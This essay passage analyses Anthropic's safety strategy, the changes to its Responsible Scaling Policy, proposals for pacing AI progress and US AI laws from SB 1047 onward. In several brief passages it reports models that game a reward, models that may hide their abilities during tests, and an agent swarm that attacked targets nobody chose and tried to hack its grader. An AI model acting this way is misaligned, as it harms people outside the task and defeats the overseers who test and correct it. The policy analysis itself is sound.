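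Anthropic's commercial position adds to the worry, because a company that depends on building better AI will find it hard to stop. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October filing for its share sale, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

Amodei's defence is that a sizable number of companies and countries could build powerful AI, so it matters who builds it and how. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices, but says that at other times it doesn't. In any case, the record cannot show that the industry is safer than it would have been without Anthropic, because nobody can observe the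 same industry without it. The main question is how fast the other companies would have moved on their own. If they would have gone almost as fast, Anthropic set a good example without speeding up the race much, but if they are racing mainly to beat Claude, it sped up the race a lot.

### Catastrophic misuse and autonomy risk

Amodei told Fridman that two risks worried him most. The first was catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to carry out cyber, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could kill thousands or even millions. The second was autonomy risk, in which an AI system acts on its own in ways its developers did not intend and cannot correct.

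On misuse, Amodei observes that few people are both able and willing to do something truly horrific, since someone with a doctorate and a good job has a great deal to lose. He worries that AI could change this by giving the ability to people who are already willing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million wants to commit mass murder and one in a hundred thousand has the skill to do it. In a world of eight billion people, 8,000 would want to. If the desire and the skill were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.08, and Amodei thinks the real overlap is smaller than chance would predict. If an AI gave the skill to anyone who asked, the number with both would rise to 8,000.

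Attackers need materials, laboratory practice and luck as well as knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it caused no known illness. In 1995 it killed 13 people with nerve gas on the city's subway. The case shows that capable people do occasionally want to commit mass murder, and that even they can find it difficult.

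On autonomy risk, Amodei pointed to problems that developers already had. When they penalised models for being too wordy, the models sometimes stopped in the middle of a program and left a placeholder for the rest of the code. It is also hard to make a model that refuses to help make smallpox but still helps a student in a graduate virology class. He saw these as small versions of a future control problem, in which a system might run a whole company without close supervision. He didn't think the problem was unsolvable, and compared it to making aeroplanes or drugs safe.

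### Rules for dangers that do not exist yet

Amodei thought neither risk was serious in 2024 and said they might never become serious. But he thought models were improving so fast that waiting for proof would be reckless. In 2023 he had told the US Senate that serious biological risks might be two to three years away.

Acting too early also causes problems. If a company calls a plainly harmless model dangerous, people will stop listening, and heavy restrictions on harmless models will turn people against safety in general. Anthropic's solution was the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), developed with others including the researcher Paul Christiano and the evaluation group METR. It consists largely of if-then commitments. Anthropic tests each new model for dangerous abilities, and if the model has one, Anthropic must apply a stated set of safeguards. The tests have to detect danger well before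 it arrives, or the safeguards will come too late.

Amodei described a scale of five AI Safety Levels (ASLs):

- ASL-1 covers systems that plainly pose neither risk, such as the chess computer Deep Blue.
- ASL-2 covered the models of 2024. They could not copy themselves and operate on their own, and they offered no meaningful help with weapons beyond what a search engine would give.
- ASL-3 models could help groups other than states to cause mass harm. They need security against theft by such groups, and filters on a narrow range of dangerous topics.
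- ASL-4 models could help even a state that already has expertise, or become the main source of the danger. They might also speed up AI research to some extent.
- ASL-5 models would exceed humanity at these tasks.

At ASL-4, a model may be clever enough to hide its abilities during a test, so its answers may no longer be reliable evidence.

The policy was already looser than this scale suggests. In the October 2024 revision, a few weeks before the episode, Anthropic had redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards, while Amodei still used the term for models. The original policy had called for a sixfold safety margin between tests and thresholds. Anthropic replaced this with informal estimates because the science of testing was not good enough to determine how large the margin should be. Anthropic also admitted small lapses in a review of its first year under the policy, including a round of tests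 that finished three days late and some tests that didn't use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

### What became of the levels

Amodei said he would not be surprised if a model reached ASL-3 in 2025, and would be very surprised if it took until 2030. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. His timing was good, but the trigger did not work as he had described. Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, although no test had shown that it was.

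He also told Fridman that Anthropic would not specify ASL-4 until it had reached ASL-3, and that this had "proven to be a wise decision". This was reasonable, since even ASL-3 was hard to define in detail. But it also meant that Anthropic had promised to meet future standards without knowing whether it could. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. In February 2026 it published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the escalating levels. It now uses the term ASL only for safeguards that already exist.

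Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

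Amodei's theory of the race to the top is that a leader's example gets other companies to raise their standards. The new policy allows for the possibility that nobody will follow when a safeguard is very expensive, which is a significant admission.

In an assessment published with version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had pushed it to develop better safeguards, especially classifiers, separate filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It also said that the ASL-3 measures had proved affordable, that rivals had adopted similar policies, that some had built similar filters for content about biological weapons, and that governments had drawn on the policies in writing laws.

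Anthropic had also expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were out before the results came in. Governments moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company also could not provide some of the security that future models might need. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, judged its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

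GovAI's analysis shows that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Amodei did not mention this when he explained the policy to Fridman the following month. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged the problem in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

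Williams and Freund still think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without its public promise to pause, because breaking that promise would have brought scrutiny. They also think an actual pause would have warned everyone else more credibly than reporting that the risk is too high and releasing the model anyway. They worry that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic also largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to black out in its reports.

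On the other side, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any rival's better ones where the cost is comparable. It also began publishing regular Risk Reports, which can cover models it uses only internally, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. They started out fairly negative about the change and became more positive, particularly because the reports and the roadmap make Anthropic more transparent. On balance, they also prefer honesty about constraints to a promise nobody would keep. Their best argument is that the old rule gave a company a reason not to find its model dangerous, because it might then have to stop. The tests were ambiguous enough to give the company plenty of room for interpretation, though that is also an argument for having someone else interpret them.

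Of the four kinds of catastrophic misuse that Amodei listed in the interview, the rewritten policy keeps only biological weapons as a formal category, now alongside chemical weapons. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks without explanation, along with a reference to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never made a full category.

### The first threshold under the new policy

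Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and version 3.4 was still current in mid-November. That version still includes a conditional pause. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has an extremely capable model and a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. In other cases it may pause but does not promise to.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic stated in a securities filing of 10 November that it had met the new policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have otherwise. For example, if models normally became nine times more powerful in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to become about 81 times more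 powerful in a year to meet it this way.

Anthropic based this determination on what it expects from future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. METR, which had seen an unredacted report on the period up to mid-July, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Zinner points out that outsiders can't check the new determination because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

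In 2024 Amodei had described some acceleration of AI research as a sign of ASL-4. Under the old policy, Anthropic would then have had to strengthen its safeguards or stop. It now has a list of goals instead, which include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The list also includes ambitious security research, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour and outside review of its Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal in October, almost three months early, by finishing an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. The company had compared the system with the efforts of outside bug hunters.

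### Pacing the frontier

Amodei had long thought there was little point in slowing down. In his September 2026 essay, he explained that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought the models of 2026 were capable enough that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

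He had changed his mind about the need for it because of AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the incident, a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He had described this kind of behavior to Fridman as a possible future risk, and it had now happened in a mild form.

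He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dissented two days earlier. This looks like a race to the top, but companies can easily agree in public without acting on it.

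On 30 November Amodei followed up with principles for legislation and some unilateral steps. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as willing to extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the law.

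Amodei still rejects a full stop, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematical statistician Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but changed that to 85 after seeing Amodei's numbers.

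Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of the measures using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 14-day wait before each new AI model is used for research would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would postpone it by about four months, far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

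The training delay does even less. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's model, which the group uses to estimate that a six-week delay in pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He calls Anthropic's measures a step in the right direction, but the group's view is that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible and that governments should use the time to negotiate with China.

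## SB 1047 and the case for narrowly aimed regulation

Amodei told Fridman that voluntary policies like Anthropic's were not enough, and that some government needed to pass rules resembling them. California's legislature had passed such a bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### What the bill required

The bill covered very few developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) imposed duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Anyone who trained such a model further took on the same duties only if that training cost more than $10 million.

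Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This mainly meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from an AI acting with little supervision. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

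If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support an earlier, stricter version of the bill. The company objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to penalise a developer for an inadequate safety plan before any harm occurred. It argued that the state might enforce the wrong methods because AI safety was so new. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own plans and the state to step in before harm occurred only if a company had no plan, didn't follow it, lied about it, or posed an imminent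 catastrophic risk. Under its proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic reasoned that an AI developer can train a model to refuse a terrorist's requests, whereas a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its laptop.

Under this approach, the threat of damages is weakest for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people.

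Wiener accepted many of the changes. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from a group that backed the bill, lists the main ones. The amendments dropped a planned Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency, limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk, and required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". Anthropic did not get everything it asked for. For example, the bill kept the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days.

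On 21 August Amodei signed a second letter, in which Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. Anthropic still worried that the rules for auditors were ambiguous and that the attorney general could go to court before any harm had occurred. The letter was well short of an endorsement, though Amodei told Fridman that no other AI company had been positive in such detail. He said Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were "pretty staunchly against" the bill. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported it in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling it the "bare minimum" and pointing out that it did not require a licence to train a model.

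In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to defining dangerous models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He added that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk.

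Later models support his point about size. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, so the bill's original threshold would have missed them. However, the bill would have let a state agency change that number from 2027, and if a threshold misses some dangerous models, that is a reason to adjust it rather than leave every model unregulated.

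### Amodei's case for rules

Amodei argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if three out of five companies take precautions, the other two can still cause the harm. Suppose, as a made-up example, that five careless companies each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 41%. If three of them cut their own risk to 1%, the total falls to 21%, and if all five do so, it falls to 5%. Voluntary precautions therefore help, but most of the remaining risk comes from the two companies that don't take them.

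He also doubted that companies would keep their promises if nobody was watching. He said some companies had promised computing power for a particular purpose and not provided it, but he didn't name them. Fortune had reported in May 2024 that OpenAI never gave its team working on the control of superintelligent AI the 20% of computing power it had promised. Anthropic has since dropped one of its own promises, a commitment to pause.

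Amodei sympathised with people who oppose regulation on principle. He thought European rules such as the GDPR privacy law had slowed innovation, and said he might oppose regulation on a lesser issue. He made an exception for AI because the risks of catastrophic misuse and AI autonomy are unusually serious, and because Anthropic's tests showed models getting better at dangerous tasks every few months.

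But he thought a bad law could be worse than none, because it would provoke the same backlash as a false alarm. He expected that if companies had to hire ten lawyers and test plainly harmless models, there would be "a durable consensus against regulation" within months. GDPR is mixed evidence for this. Amodei cited it as a reason people distrust new rules, but it has been in force since 2018 and the European Commission did not propose loosening it until late 2025, so a burdensome law can last a long time.

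He therefore wanted "surgical" regulation, meaning rules that targeted only the serious risks and that companies could comply with. The August letter had set out three requirements for such a law: it must make companies be open about their safety practices, give them an incentive to make those practices work, and impose as few other burdens as possible.

Amodei thought both sides had argued badly over SB 1047. Some opponents said it would drive companies out of California, although it applied to any company doing business there, wherever it was based. He called such claims "mostly nonsense". He thought supporters cheered for any regulation and didn't understand how a clumsy law could hurt their cause. He wanted the most reasonable people on each side to sit down together.

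### Objections

Of SB 1047's opponents, Amodei most respected Dean Ball, a policy analyst who warned that regulations can grow beyond their original purpose. Ball had some grounds for concern, because the bill's definition of critical harm ended with a vague category of "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which Anthropic had asked the legislature to remove. But the state agency could not have extended the rules to small start-ups, since it could change the threshold for computing power but not the $100 million minimum cost.

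Others suspect regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to suit itself. In June 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says and claimed Amodei thought AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Nvidia later said "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation. Amodei called Huang's claim an outrageous lie and said he had never suggested anything like it.

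The record mostly supports Amodei. SB 1047 exempted small companies, and most large companies opposed it, even though they ought to gain from regulatory capture. Nvidia also has an interest in the dispute, since Amodei wants to restrict its chip sales to China. Still, a law that requires what Anthropic already does costs Anthropic less than it costs rivals such as Meta.

The objection about open models, which anyone can download and modify, is stronger than Amodei acknowledged. SB 1047 would have required developers of models above its computing threshold to take reasonable care over modified copies. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer cannot recall it, so the safest way to comply might have been not to release the model openly. However, the shutdown duty would have applied only to copies that the developer controlled, and Meta's largest open model in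 2024 fell below the threshold.

Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, raises the more basic question of whether AI companies should be setting their own limits at all. Amodei agrees that they shouldn't be the only ones to do so. In 2024, however, Anthropic wanted each company to decide what went into its safety plan, arguing that companies knew best which precautions worked. That was a fair point about expertise, but it left a company free to write a weak plan and follow it, with only the threat of liability to discourage this.

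### The laws that followed

Amodei told Fridman, "we really need to do something in 2025", and said he would be worried if nothing had happened by the end of that year. In California, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Both laws focus on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had criticised a year earlier.

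| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Published, with a duty of reasonable care | Published; the company decides what is in it | Published; the company decides what is in it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
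| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 is close to what Anthropic asked for in 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It requires transparency, applies to few companies and makes it illegal to mislead the public about safety plans. Developers must also give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among the supporters, but several technology trade groups still opposed the bill or demanded amendments, so it did not bring the consensus Amodei had hoped for from a more narrowly aimed law. The law did win some support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology.

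The weak part of SB 53 is its penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes. The RAISE Act requires faster reporting and sets higher fines for repeat violations, but like SB 53 it relies mainly on companies' own accounts of what they do.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, does more to address Amodei's worry that companies will break their promises. It resembles the other two laws, but according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, two years later than they would have under SB 1047. None of the three laws makes a company with a poor safety plan more likely to be liable for a catastrophe, an incentive Anthropic wanted in 2024. The laws reach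 beyond their three states because the leading American developers do business in all of them, but there is still no single national standard.

### Washington in 2026

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In 2025 some of its members tried to block state AI regulation without creating federal rules to replace it. Amodei publicly opposed the attempt, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws.

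The administration has nonetheless become more involved. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

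This arrangement is the opposite of what Amodei means by "surgical." It gives the government great power over releases, companies can't tell in advance what they must do, and the public can't check whether officials treat every company equally.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes two policy scholars on its chances. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto any such law, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

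### Five principles for a stronger law

Amodei began asking for more than transparency laws in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had at first supported only those laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He wrote that the risks were now clear, especially after Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a model could find and exploit software flaws. He called for regulation like that of aircraft, with mandatory testing and government power to block unsafe models.

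In November he set out five principles for legislation on frontier models, the most capable ones:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, internal use or even training.
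- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One method would be a waiting period before a new model could help to build the next.
- The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the last of these, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would stop a model that reached a threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train.

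Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can add to, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with that law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

These proposals go much further than anything Amodei asked for in the interview, where he wanted a uniform version of what most leading companies had already promised to do, with someone checking that they did it. He now wants the state to be able to stop a company before any harm occurs, which is a much stronger form of the pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic tried to remove from SB 1047. The August 2024 letter had left room for this change by saying that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. But waiting has left California without the almost a year's experience of outside audits that it would have had by now under SB 1047.

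The new powers would also depend on someone being able to tell whether a model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises the related idea of making companies prove to auditors that a model is safe before they deploy it. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make that case convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so under commercial pressure the auditors could approve risky models. Anthropic made a similar objection to SB 1047 in July 2024, warning that state agencies might be wrong about which precautions work.
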